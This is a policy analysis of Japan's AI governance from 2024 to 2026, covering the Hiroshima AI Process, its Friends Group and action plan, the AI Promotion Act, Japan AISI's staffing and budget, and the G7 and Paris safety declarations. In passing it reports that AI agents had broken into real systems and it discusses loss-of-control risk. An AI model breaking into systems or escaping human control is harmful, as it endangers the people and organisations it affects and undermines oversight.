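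In a September 2026 accord with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

| | Legally binding | Developers covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting framework | No | Any eligible organisation that volunteers | OECD staff check eligibility, completeness and links |
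| EU AI Act | Yes | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | The Commission can evaluate models |
| White House accord | No | Six companies | Auditors hired by the companies |

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting it, and the value of the audits will depend on standards that the administration has not yet published. But an outsider would at least look at the company's controls, which OECD staff do not do. The accord also includes Meta and Nvidia, two frontier developers that did not report to the OECD in 2025 or 2026.

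## Japan's diplomacy around the framework, 2024 to 2026

Japan handed the G7 presidency to Italy in January 2024, so it could no longer set the G7's agenda and needed another way to promote the HAIP. In May 2024 it launched the Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries and regions that support the process. By March 2026 the Friends Group had 66 members, and the Partners' Community, a companion body for companies and other organisations, had 38.

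### What members agree to

Governments that join the Friends Group take on almost no obligations. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA’s attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026), describes the group as a voluntary framework for countries that "support the spirit" of the HAIP, and MIC uses nearly the same words. Neither ministry mentions a fee, a law that members must pass or a report they must file. Members also do not have to get their companies to report to the OECD, and companies in some member countries are not eligible to report.

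Japan has good reasons to ask so little of the group's members. The G7 wrote the Code of Conduct without most of them, and a government is more likely to endorse the spirit of a text it did not help write than to accept duties under it. A large membership also helps Japan present the code as more than a rich countries' project. But a government can join just to stay on good terms with Japan, so the size of the group is weak evidence that its members worry about frontier risk.

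Both groups have kept growing. In *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) counts 69 countries and the European Union on MIC's Friends Group list for August 2026, and 52 organisations in the Partners' Community by October. He adds that a larger Friends Group does not by itself lead to more company reports.

### Two meetings in Tokyo

The Friends Group first met in person on 27 and 28 February 2025, three weeks after the OECD launched the reporting framework. Officials presented their countries' AI policies and heard about the framework, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, sent a video message about international cooperation.

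Japan used the meeting to launch the Partners' Community, which was meant to help member governments put the HAIP into practice and to get more AI companies to report to the OECD. Four of its 16 founding members were the OECD, the World Bank, SaferAI and the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), which runs much of Japan's foreign aid. The other 12 were companies that Japan and the OECD had already recruited and that had pledged to report, so at first the community mostly gave existing participants a second role.

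Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* that 190 people attended the second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026. The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted it. Participants came from 34 of the 66 Friends Group members, counting Japan, and 32 of the 38 partner organisations. Nine countries sent someone of ministerial rank: Japan, Cambodia, Finland, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Peru and Switzerland. Japan was the only G7 member among them, which suggests that the meeting mattered more to its relations with countries outside the G7 than to its relations with the G7.

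Over the two days, participants discussed AI governance and "social deployment", meaning the use of AI across society. The OECD announced the pilot of the revised questionnaire that became version 2.0, and the World Bank announced an AI Academy to train people, mainly in developing countries. At the end, the hosts presented an action plan for the coming year.

### The Action Plan 2026

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) set out seven types of action in the plan, all voluntary. The last column below sorts them by their main purpose.

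| Action | Led by, for example | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops on the OECD's AI Principles and the reporting framework | OECD, MIC, Thailand's foreign ministry | General AI governance |
| Seminars and roundtables on governance and transparency | MIC, Egypt, Singapore, Anthropic, SaferAI | General AI governance, with one project on frontier risk |
| Websites with information about AI governance | Anthropic, Fujitsu, KDDI, Microsoft | General AI governance |
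| Studies of how the HAIP fits with other governance frameworks | MIC, Singapore, Fayston Preparatory School | General AI governance |
| Websites with examples of how to deploy AI | MIC, Google, NTT, OpenAI | Adoption |
| AI Academy courses on skills, infrastructure, small models and local languages | World Bank, MIC | Development aid |
| Programmes for young AI talent, including in developing countries | JICA, Microsoft, Asian Productivity Organization | Development aid |

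None of the seven actions is specifically about frontier risk. MIC leads or helps to lead five of them, so Japan had plenty of opportunity to add one on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Thailand, Egypt and Singapore are the only other governments that lead an action through a ministry or regulator. Most of the other leaders are companies, international bodies and non-profits.

An annex describes what 20 organisations offered to contribute.

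| Organisation | Contribution | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | A workshop on modelling large-scale risks to society from frontier AI | Frontier risk |
| Anthropic | Its published safety tests and Responsible Scaling Policy, and data on AI use | Frontier risk and adoption |
| Infocomm Media Development Authority (Singapore) | A comparison of the Code of Conduct with a Southeast Asian guide, and sessions on chatbots and AI agents | Governance |
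| Thailand's foreign ministry | A workshop to test an OECD policy toolkit | Governance |
| Adobe | A seminar on recording where digital content comes from | Governance |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | A web page, webinar and newsletter items about the HAIP | Governance |
| Fayston Preparatory School | A comparison of the reporting framework with rules for schools | Governance |
| Fujitsu | Research on risk assessment and secure AI | Governance |
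| ISACA, a professional association | A roundtable on training people in AI governance | Governance |
| KDDI | A website on AI security | Governance |
| NTT | Lessons from governing AI in nearly 1,000 group companies | Governance |
| Autodesk | Transparency cards for its AI features, and free tools for students | Governance and adoption |
| Google | Structured documentation of models, and AI for health, science and jobs | Governance and adoption |
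| Microsoft | Its governance practices, and training courses | Governance and adoption |
| Salesforce | A report on trusted AI, and training courses | Governance and adoption |
| Asian Productivity Organization | Podcasts, panel discussions and student internships | Adoption |
| Business Software Alliance | Policy proposals to speed up business use of AI | Adoption |
| JICA | Online AI education for developing countries | Development aid |
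| UN Development Programme | Help with AI strategy for more than 20 countries, and access to computing in Africa | Development aid |
| Network of GPAI expert centres | Student communities in developing countries | Development aid |

The only contribution entirely about frontier risk is a workshop from SaferAI, a small European non-profit. Anthropic's contribution is partly about frontier risk, but it lists documents that Anthropic already published. Anthropic also wrote that it reports on its scaling policy through the HAIP framework, although its 2025 report contained little more than the policy's name. OpenAI's only contribution is sharing deployment examples.

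Several other companies described existing work. Autodesk, for example, mentioned about 40 transparency cards it had already published. The UN Development Programme's entry includes a plan to raise $10 billion and unlock 40 million jobs by 2035, which is far more than the Friends Group could organise. The Friends Group's plan is therefore partly a list of what its members were already doing. It also includes no way to check whether the promised events took place.

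Almost nothing in the main product of Japan's largest event for the HAIP would make a frontier model safer. Its emphasis on skills and adoption is still reasonable for many of the members. Cambodia and Laos have no companies building frontier models, and their governments may gain more from trained officials and models that work in Khmer or Lao than from a workshop on biological weapons. Governments can also discuss dangerous capabilities elsewhere, such as in the international network of AI safety institutes.

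### Takaichi's message to the meeting

Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, opened her message by writing that she had made AI "a cornerstone of our national growth strategy". She wrote that promoting innovation required a safe, secure and trustworthy AI "ecosystem" (Takaichi (2026), in *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*). Noriko Horiuchi, a state minister at MIC, delivered the message.

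Takaichi presented safety mainly as a condition for growth, much as Japan's AI Strategic Council had done in 2023. The same three categories apply to her message:

- **Frontier risk:** nothing explicit. She called for minimising AI's risks, "including those related to information security", which could cover AI-enabled cyberattacks but could equally mean leaks of company data. She did not mention weapons or loss of control.
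- **General AI governance:** a history of Japan's role, the shared principles of the HAIP and a short reference to ensuring AI safety.
- **Adoption and development aid:** public and private investment, models that reflect local languages and cultures, training, joint research and AI solutions to each country's social problems.

Takaichi herself had proposed the G7 talks on AI development principles that Iida counts as the start of Japan's efforts, when she was minister for internal affairs in 2016. She had a long record of supporting international AI guidelines, but she recalled entering those talks with "great expectations for the potential of AI" and did not mention danger as a reason for them.

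Tomoaki Shimada, a vice-minister at the foreign ministry, repeated her main points in his closing remarks. He called AI a pillar of Japan's growth strategy and spoke of building AI ecosystems with developing countries. Both speeches therefore reflected the government's general position in March 2026.

### The process under Canada and France

Italy kept the HAIP central in 2024 by starting work on the questionnaire. Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025 and hosted the group's technology ministers that December. MIC presented the second Tokyo meeting as building on the ministers' talks and on India's AI summit in February 2026, and devoted half of the meeting's programme to deployment. MIC explained in a one-page Japanese summary, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, that the G7, the G20 and the AI summits had all stressed both governance and deployment.

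The emphasis on deployment probably helped keep other governments interested in the HAIP. It also diluted the process, because a body that promotes almost any good use of AI can fill its agenda without discussing severe risks.

France took over the G7 presidency in 2026. At their meeting in May, the G7 digital ministers praised the revision of the reporting framework and called the HAIP an important platform. They also welcomed the Action Plan and the further expansion of the Friends Group to developing countries, according to 春夏冬. The leaders discussed AI over lunch at their summit in Evian on 17 June, which Takaichi attended. According to a caption in 首相官邸's *Ｇ７エビアン・サミット* (2026), the topic was how to ensure that AI is adopted safely, rapidly and efficiently.

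Japan also built AI partnerships outside the G7's formal meetings. It started initiatives with India in August 2025, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in October and the Central Asian countries in December. In April 2026 it issued a joint statement with France on AI safety, the use of AI for security, and training in other countries. *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催 総務・経産・文科などの関係者も出席* (春夏冬, 2026) takes this list from the foreign ministry. The ministry regards AI as a technology that affects national power, which would be a reason for AI diplomacy even if frontier models posed no severe risk.

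### The G7 ministers and South Korea, October 2026

By the autumn, AI agents from several leading developers had broken into real systems, and severe risks had moved much higher on the diplomatic agenda. France called an online meeting of G7 digital ministers on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people online. All G7 members, including the United States, took part.

France issued a chair's statement on the first topic. 春夏冬 reports that it covers two kinds of risk from frontier models. The models themselves could cause harm through cybersecurity problems or unintended behaviour, which might lead to loss of control. People could misuse them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. Loss of control is the main addition to the dangers listed in the Code of Conduct.

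The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release. According to the statement, G7 members need a coordinated approach to understanding risks and incidents and sharing information about them. It also mentions a possible high-level group, because four separate G7 channels deal with parts of the problem:

- the digital and technology working group
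- a working group of national cybersecurity agencies
- a group of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities
- a cyber group under the foreign ministers

The ministers did not decide to create the group. A chair's statement also carries less weight than a joint declaration, because the presidency issues it in its own name. Even so, this one addresses frontier risk much more directly than anything Japan produced at the Tokyo meeting seven months earlier.

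The statement treats the HAIP and the ministers' May declaration as a basis for further cooperation, and includes the reporting framework among the existing work that the G7 could use. 春夏冬 sees this as a gain for Japan, which can contribute a process it already runs instead of competing to design and lead a new body. But the reporting framework does little to help share information about incidents, one of the ministers' main aims, because the OECD does not ask companies to describe them.

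Japan's internal affairs minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told the meeting that the HAIP must respond quickly to new risks and technology. He offered three contributions:

- cooperation on safety with other G7 countries and the OECD, including risk assessment and information sharing
- use of the Friends Group to spread the G7's values
- work with like-minded and developing countries to build trustworthy AI ecosystems

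The first could bear directly on frontier risk. The other two continue what Japan had been doing since 2024.

Japanese and South Korean officials met in Seoul the next day for their second round of AI talks. They discussed trustworthy AI ecosystems, responses to frontier AI, governance under the HAIP and elsewhere, and cooperation with other countries. The published summary of the first round, held in Tokyo in February, had not listed frontier AI as a separate item. Japan also sent a broader team than in February, with officials from MIC, the industry and education ministries and the Cabinet Office as well as the foreign ministry.

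The two sides agreed to keep meeting. The foreign ministry's announcement does not mention a joint statement or a specific project, as 春夏冬 points out. Earlier that month, 30 people from the two countries' AI safety institutes had held their first joint technical workshop. They compared ways to test AI in several languages and discussed AI security. The Korean side also presented its methods for red-teaming models that handle images as well as text.

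### The November meeting hosted by France

Japan and France discussed AI security in Tokyo on 5 November, in a regular dialogue that also covered mobile networks, quantum technology and protecting young people online, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). Four days later, President Emmanuel Macron chaired an international call on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

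Takaichi joined online. She said that cutting-edge AI posed new security challenges, such as loss of control and its use in cyberattacks. She said these challenges crossed borders and made international cooperation essential (Jiji Press (2026), in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*). She also wanted countries to discuss how to deal with risks while making innovation easier.

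This was a clear change from her March message, in which the only risk she named was information security. The agent incidents over the summer are a likely reason, though almost any leader would have spoken about security at Macron's meeting, given its subject.

Takaichi also said that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. She had asked her AI minister in July, before the meeting, to arrange one, according to 首相官邸's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). She linked the summit then to using trustworthy AI to transform economies and societies around the world, and in November to international cooperation under Japan's "free and open Indo-Pacific" policy. The summit would therefore probably cover frontier risk, adoption and regional influence.

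**What the declaration contains.** The governments and companies that signed the closing document committed themselves to common ways of evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They gave particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and to growing autonomy and loss of control. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes several specific promises:

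- the signatories will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format
- developers will disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models
- developers will have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use
- governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers
- governments, researchers and developers will work on sharing information about serious incidents and on early warnings

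The declaration also calls for credible, independent outside evaluation and for strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, neither of which the reporting framework requires. But the declaration has no deadlines or penalties, and the developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". The *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, which the French presidency (Élysée) published in 2026, contains the same passage naming the Hiroshima process first among the earlier efforts that had laid the groundwork.

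On 11 November, Sumikai, a German-language news site about Japan, reported that Takaichi had called for closer cooperation but had not signed the closing document (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*). Two government lists cast doubt on the claim that she had not signed.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
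|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Ten, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

Japan was missing from the first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). But according to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements and the list was being updated. The Dutch government named Japan among the signatories the next day. Ziegler may have relied on an earlier list.

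Japan therefore probably signed, but the evidence is not conclusive. The Dutch list could contain mistakes. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list, without explanation. Jiji Press reported Takaichi's remarks without saying whether Japan had signed. No Japanese official source has been found that confirms the signature or explains Japan's absence from the first list. If Japan declined, its reason is unknown.

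The United States, Germany and Italy appear on neither list. If the Dutch list is right, Japan accepted a more specific text on frontier risk than three of its G7 partners would sign, at least in the first two days. Its promise to comply strictly with national safety standards would also mean more if Japan had such standards. Two days after the meeting, a Japanese government working group considered a draft of binding safety duties for high-performance AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

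## Japan's law, AI plan and safety institute, 2024 to 2026

Japan relied on developers to act voluntarily at home as well as abroad. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, three months after the OECD launched the reporting framework, and the act took full effect in September. It contains no mandatory safety standards for developers and no penalties.

### The AI Promotion Act

The law is mainly industrial policy. The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) states that its purpose is to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy. Article 3 adds the aims of keeping Japan able to develop AI itself and making its AI industries more competitive. The same article warns that improper use of AI could lead to crime, leaks of personal data or copyright infringement. Weapons and loss of control are not mentioned, and national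 security appears only as a reason AI is important.

Under Article 7, companies that develop AI products or use AI in their business should try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. Most of those measures are guidance, so it is hard to say what a company would have to do to break this duty.

Under Article 16, the government studies AI trends and cases where AI has harmed people's rights. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures". The act does not let officials demand a company's test results, inspect its offices or stop a release. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, says the government may also publicly disclose relevant information when a company violates its duties. Bad publicity could worry a large company, as could removal from the OECD's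 list.

If a developer released a new model in Japan knowing that it helps beginners break into computer networks, officials could use this act to investigate with whatever information they could obtain, advise the company to add safeguards and perhaps publicise the case. They could not fine the company or make it withdraw the model.

MIC and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) justify this approach in their *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) by arguing that laws lag behind AI technology and that detailed obligations might hold back innovation. Both are fair concerns, but they count more against detailed rules for every AI product than against a short list of duties for the few companies that build frontier models.

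### The Code of Conduct in Japan's guidelines

The act requires the government to write guidelines that follow "international norms". It does not mention the HAIP, but officials understood these norms to include it. A timeline in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a set of Cabinet Office slides from early 2026, describes the act as providing for guidelines in line with the HAIP.

The guidelines came from the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, which the act created. The prime minister chairs it, and the whole cabinet belongs to it. Its *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), dated 19 December, says that businesses, including foreign ones, should use international norms. A footnote gives the Code of Conduct as an example.

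A footnote also suggests the reporting framework, alongside the management standard ISO 42001, as a way for companies to manage AI risks and meet their social responsibilities. The headquarters expected companies that explain such work publicly to "enhance corporate value and secure competitive advantage".

The act, the guideline and the government's two AI plans offer reporting companies neither preference in public procurement nor funding. The Brookings reviewers recommended a procurement preference in January 2026. This would have fit easily into Japan's plans, because the government already wanted to use its own purchases to make AI more trustworthy. It could have asked suppliers of advanced AI for a current OECD report, with little burden on either side.

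The guideline's own text also has less on frontier risk than the Code of Conduct. Its advice to businesses includes assessing and reducing the risk that people will misuse AI for crimes, including cyberattacks and fraud. Most of the other safety advice concerns false answers, bias, disinformation and malfunctions. A developer would have to follow the footnote to the code to find the G7's warnings about biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

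MIC and METI's guidelines for business are closer to what Japan promoted abroad. The two ministries issued them in April 2024 and updated them in March 2026. One section, based on the HAIP's Guiding Principles, is for businesses involved in advanced AI systems. Japan therefore asked its own developers to do what it recommended to others, and compliance was voluntary in both cases.

### The first AI plan

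The act also requires the government to adopt a national AI plan. The cabinet approved the first, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December. Its central aim was to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", and its four parts covered using AI, developing it, governing it and adapting society to it.

Officials were worried about Japan falling behind in AI. *AISIへの期待*, a Cabinet Office presentation (齊藤, 2026), puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $0.93 billion in Japan and $109 billion in the United States. In a survey for the same year, 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 70% in the United States and 81% in China.

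The plan addressed risk largely because public anxiety could slow the spread of AI. The risks the government listed included false answers, discrimination, crime, privacy, disinformation and cyberattacks, but it did not treat frontier models as a separate problem. It promised to double the staff of Japan AISI and to keep promoting the HAIP.

### The revision after Claude Mythos

The government meant to review the plan about once a year, but it published a draft revision on 19 June 2026, after less than six months. Computer Weekly (2026) linked the move to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic says that Mythos, when directed to, can find and exploit thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, with little further human help.

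The cabinet adopted the revision on 14 July (Japan's Cabinet Office, *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan*, 2026). The full text, *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), refers many times to "highly capable frontier AI". The table sorts the plan's main promises by purpose.

| What the government promised | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Have Japan AISI evaluate frontier models, to help deter threats to national security | Frontier risk |
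| Keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act and other rules as frontier models advance | Frontier risk |
| Take a lead in international talks on governing frontier AI | Frontier risk |
| Collect and share information about AI vulnerabilities and incidents internationally | Frontier risk and cybersecurity |
| Respond to AI-enabled crime and terrorism, including chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism | Frontier risk and cybersecurity |
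| Use frontier models to find flaws in critical government systems | Cybersecurity |
| Warn infrastructure operators and software suppliers, and try out stronger defences in finance first | Cybersecurity |
| Spread AI agents, robots and industry-specific AI through the economy | Industrial policy |
| Expand data centres, chip production and Japanese AI models | Industrial policy |

The cybersecurity promises are the most concrete. Several belong to a package called Project YATA-Shield, and 12 ministries and other government bodies share the work. This work matters because large AI-enabled cyberattacks are a frontier risk, but most of it protects Japanese systems from dangerous models without making the models any safer. For example, repairing a flaw in a tax database stops attackers from using that flaw, whichever model they have, but it doesn't stop a model from helping someone design a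 biological virus.

The government was much vaguer about other severe risks. It mentioned chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism once, and the only example it gave there of a measure was a better response to cyber incidents. It did not name loss of control. The closest it came was to warn that chains of malfunctions could cause large-scale failures and to promise to develop technical controls.

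None of the promises requires a developer to do anything before releasing a frontier model. The government did not set a capability level that would trigger extra safeguards, and it did not require developers to give Japan AISI access to their models. It assigned ministries to each task, mostly without a deadline or a budget. The review of the act was potentially the most important promise because it could lead to binding duties.

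The government also wanted organisations throughout Japan to redesign their work around AI agents, the technology behind many of these risks. In the same plan, it warned that agents could carry out cyberattacks on their own and make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Japan can promote agents and limit their risks if safeguards spread as fast as agents do, but the plan has much more detail on spreading agents than on limiting them.

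### Japan AISI's staff and work

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (AISI Japan, 2026) describes the institute as a result of the HAIP discussions. The Cabinet Office's account instead begins with Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, after which Britain and the United States founded institutes and Prime Minister Kishida ordered one for Japan. The discussions and the summit probably both contributed. The institute belongs to a public IT agency under METI, and its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO.

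The Cabinet Office's slides compare it with its British and American counterparts.

| | Japan | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including people with other posts | More than 200, about 90 of them specialists | About 30 in 2024 |
| Staff target | 200 | 300 | 80 |
| Budget | ¥380 million (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget) | £100 million at the start, about ¥20 billion | $10 million in 2024, about ¥1.5 billion |

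The British sum is more than 50 times the Japanese one, although an initial budget and a single supplementary budget are not strictly comparable. Judging by the American figures, a small staff was not unusual in 2024. But the American institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test frontier models before release, and the British one had privileged access to leading models. The slides list nothing similar for Japan.

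Officials wrote that Japan AISI had too few people and too little money to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, so it had mainly produced guides for companies. It had not checked models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. Other organizations produced much of its technical output. For example, a national research institute made a dataset for safer answers in Japanese, and contractors including NEC built a tool that automatically checks for harmful answers. Japan AISI released both under its own name.

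Japan AISI wrote one guide on what to look for when evaluating an AI system and another on red-teaming. In fiscal 2025 it added detailed steps to the red-teaming guide after a trial on a prototype system, and released its evaluation tool as open-source software, according to AISI Japan's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*. It also led work on joint testing in the international network of safety institutes. A company like Preferred Networks, which had told the OECD that it was only considering red-teaming for its language models, could use such a guide to get started, but the government cannot learn from a guide how dangerous a particular frontier model is.

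### Plans to expand the institute

In December 2025, Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200 at Japan AISI, as in Britain. A subcommittee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed going from 30 to 60 as a first step, with secondments from every ministry and salaries above normal civil service levels. It also wanted developers around the world to commission Japan AISI to evaluate their frontier models before release. This would help reduce frontier risk, but it depends on developers choosing to request evaluations. The July 2026 plan promised more recruitment but didn't give a target or the current number of staff.

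The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the safety institute, about 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's. The money covered updated work on AI-enabled cyberattacks, tests of Japanese-language answers, guidelines for AI agents, research on robot safety, and a study of how to evaluate frontier models and other advanced systems in advance. At the time, officials were still looking for a stable source of funding.

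METI's part of this work was modest. Its *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) sets targets of one guide, one tool for testing the newest AI systems, three datasets and one evaluation program, along with a scheme for certifying AI systems. The planned benchmarks cover bias, information leaks, attempts to get round safeguards, security, agents and robots, but none is listed for biological or chemical weapons. METI said it aimed to increase private investment in AI, reasoning that companies will spend more if they can check that a system is safe.

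Japan AISI describes its purpose in similar terms. *JAI-Trust* (村上, 2026), a presentation on a project to build Japanese safety and security benchmarks, gives the institute's aim as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. One of the institute's three roles is to help prevent AI from threatening national security or people's lives and property. The other two are to spread reliable AI products and to strengthen Japan's AI industry through international standards. An institute is more likely to give lower priority to rare, severe risks when most of its goals concern adoption, though it can still do good safety work for commercial reasons.

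In October 2025, Japan AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic. The two agreed to share information and good practice on evaluations, develop tools for measuring models' abilities and risks, and discuss how the technology is developing. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention access to unreleased models, which an institute needs to find dangerous abilities before the models reach the public.

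The institute does not check Japanese companies' reports to the OECD. Ema and colleagues suggested in July 2025 that the institute could advise companies before and after they report, offer templates and tutorials, and help them explain their testing accurately. The institute already writes guides, so this role would suit it, but neither of the government's AI plans gave it the role. It could have more influence by testing models itself, because the OECD now asks companies whether a government safety institute takes part in their testing.

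### What Japan spent on AI

Safety received little funding compared with industrial policy in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. The Prime Minister's Office puts that budget's AI measures at ¥438 billion, up from ¥165.3 billion in the previous year's supplementary budget.

| Purpose | Billion yen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI | 360.5 | 82% |
| Using AI | 50.2 | 11% |
| Governance | 24.0 | 5% |
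| Adapting society | 3.3 | 1% |

The totals exclude programmes whose AI spending officials could not separate out. Japan AISI's ¥8.8 billion was about 2% of the total, and the government budgeted about 41 times that amount for developing AI. The governance line also covered other work, such as technology against disinformation, safety rules for robots, and training in Southeast Asia. Its last item, foreign ministry support for governance based on the HAIP, was apparently ¥40 million, or roughly 0.01% of the total. Total spending on the HAIP was probably higher, because MIC's spending on it has no separate line.

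These shares do not prove that Japan neglected safety, because supercomputers and data centres cost far more than tests, and even a well-funded safety institute would take a small part of such a budget. A comparison with Britain is more useful. Japan's ¥8.8 billion was a little under half of what Britain initially gave its institute, so by 2026 Japan was much closer to Britain in funding than in experience and access to models. The increase is some of the best evidence that Japan's interest in AI safety went beyond diplomacy, though the money also paid for work on ordinary harms and industrial robots.

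The government's industrial ambitions were much larger. Takaichi promised to invest more than ¥1 trillion in AI measures and announced a new tax break for investment. The July plan cites projections of more than ¥100 trillion in public and private investment in AI and related semiconductors by fiscal 2040.

### New goals and looser rules in November 2026

The governing Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (May 2026) calls for Japan to stop arguing about "more vs less regulation" and to design trust through a mixture of rules, technical controls and public understanding. It also recommends that Japan turn that trust into a competitive advantage.

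On 25 November, Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reported that the government would use revisions to Japan's three main national security documents later in the year to declare its aim of becoming a leading AI nation after the United States and China. The government also planned to rely less on foreign AI, invest heavily in self-driving vehicles and robots, and develop technology that other countries cannot do without. This is industrial policy with a security purpose, since a country that depends on foreign AI could lose access to it in a crisis. That concern is separate from the danger that AI itself may cause severe harm.

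The government was also looking for rules to relax. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*, published on 29 November, reports that the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council had begun to discuss rules that hold back AI and self-driving technology. The council aimed to settle its recommendations around May 2027. Takaichi asked it to focus on measures that would carry out the growth strategy.

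In the same month, the government considered stricter rules for the most capable models. The working group's draft would add new safety duties and orders backed by penalties to the AI Promotion Act, 日本時事新聞 reported. If enacted, it would require some developers to take safety measures that Japan had so far only recommended. Japan could reasonably make it easier to put self-driving buses on the road while requiring developers of frontier models to test them for dangerous abilities.

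## How Japan's support for the framework has been explained

In explaining Japan's support for the HAIP, some writers on Japanese AI policy stress the dangers of AI, while others stress Japan's standing abroad or the interests of business. Most of those who have written about the subject at length have worked for the Japanese government, advised it or received its funding. They know the process well but have reasons to describe it favorably.

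### Concern about risk

One explanation is that Japan chose a voluntary code and stayed with it because it took the risks of frontier models seriously. American companies build most of these models, so Japan cannot make them safe alone and needs other governments and foreign developers to accept some common expectations. On this view, it could reasonably prefer a modest text that dozens of countries support to a strict one that few would sign. It would then have to keep the text in use for years so that governments could ask for more as they learned more.

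No published author seems to make this case in full, but several make parts of it. Masaaki Taira, a former minister for digital affairs and cybersecurity, connects the HAIP most directly to severe risks. In a June 2026 speech, summarised by the organiser in Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026), he named four dangers that no country can manage alone: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that evolve on their own, and loss of human control. He presented the HAIP as one of Japan's contributions to a common response.

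But Taira also wanted international governance modelled on how the world learned to manage nuclear weapons, and he insisted that it include China. The HAIP can only be a first step by his own standard, because it has no inspections and Chinese developers cannot report under the OECD's rules.

Ayako Takemi of the University of Tokyo, who has advised the government, makes the best argument for patience. In *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, Takemi writes that summit declarations alone rarely lead to lasting cooperation. The HAIP instead gave participants a shared vocabulary through repeated questionnaires, consultations, meetings and reports. This is a good reason to judge the process over several years. However, the argument would apply equally to cooperation on watermarks, because it explains how cooperation grows but does little to identify which dangers the cooperation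 is meant to reduce.

Hiroki Habuka, a law professor at Kyoto University, argues that Japan would choose a text that many countries can accept because it wants "interoperability". Under this approach, countries keep their own laws and values but agree on enough for their systems to work together. He contrasts this with the United States, which he thinks wants to export its values along with its technology. Habuka used to work on digital policy at METI and now heads an association of nearly 100 companies. He makes this argument in *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank.

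Habuka also argues that Japan kept its AI policy steady in 2025 while the United States and the EU shifted towards competitiveness. In a March interview, CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), he said the American retreat from AI regulation did not undermine the cooperation Japan had promoted, because every country still struggled to make regulation keep up with the technology. However, the policy he describes is mainly one of promoting AI, which a government could maintain without being worried about frontier models.

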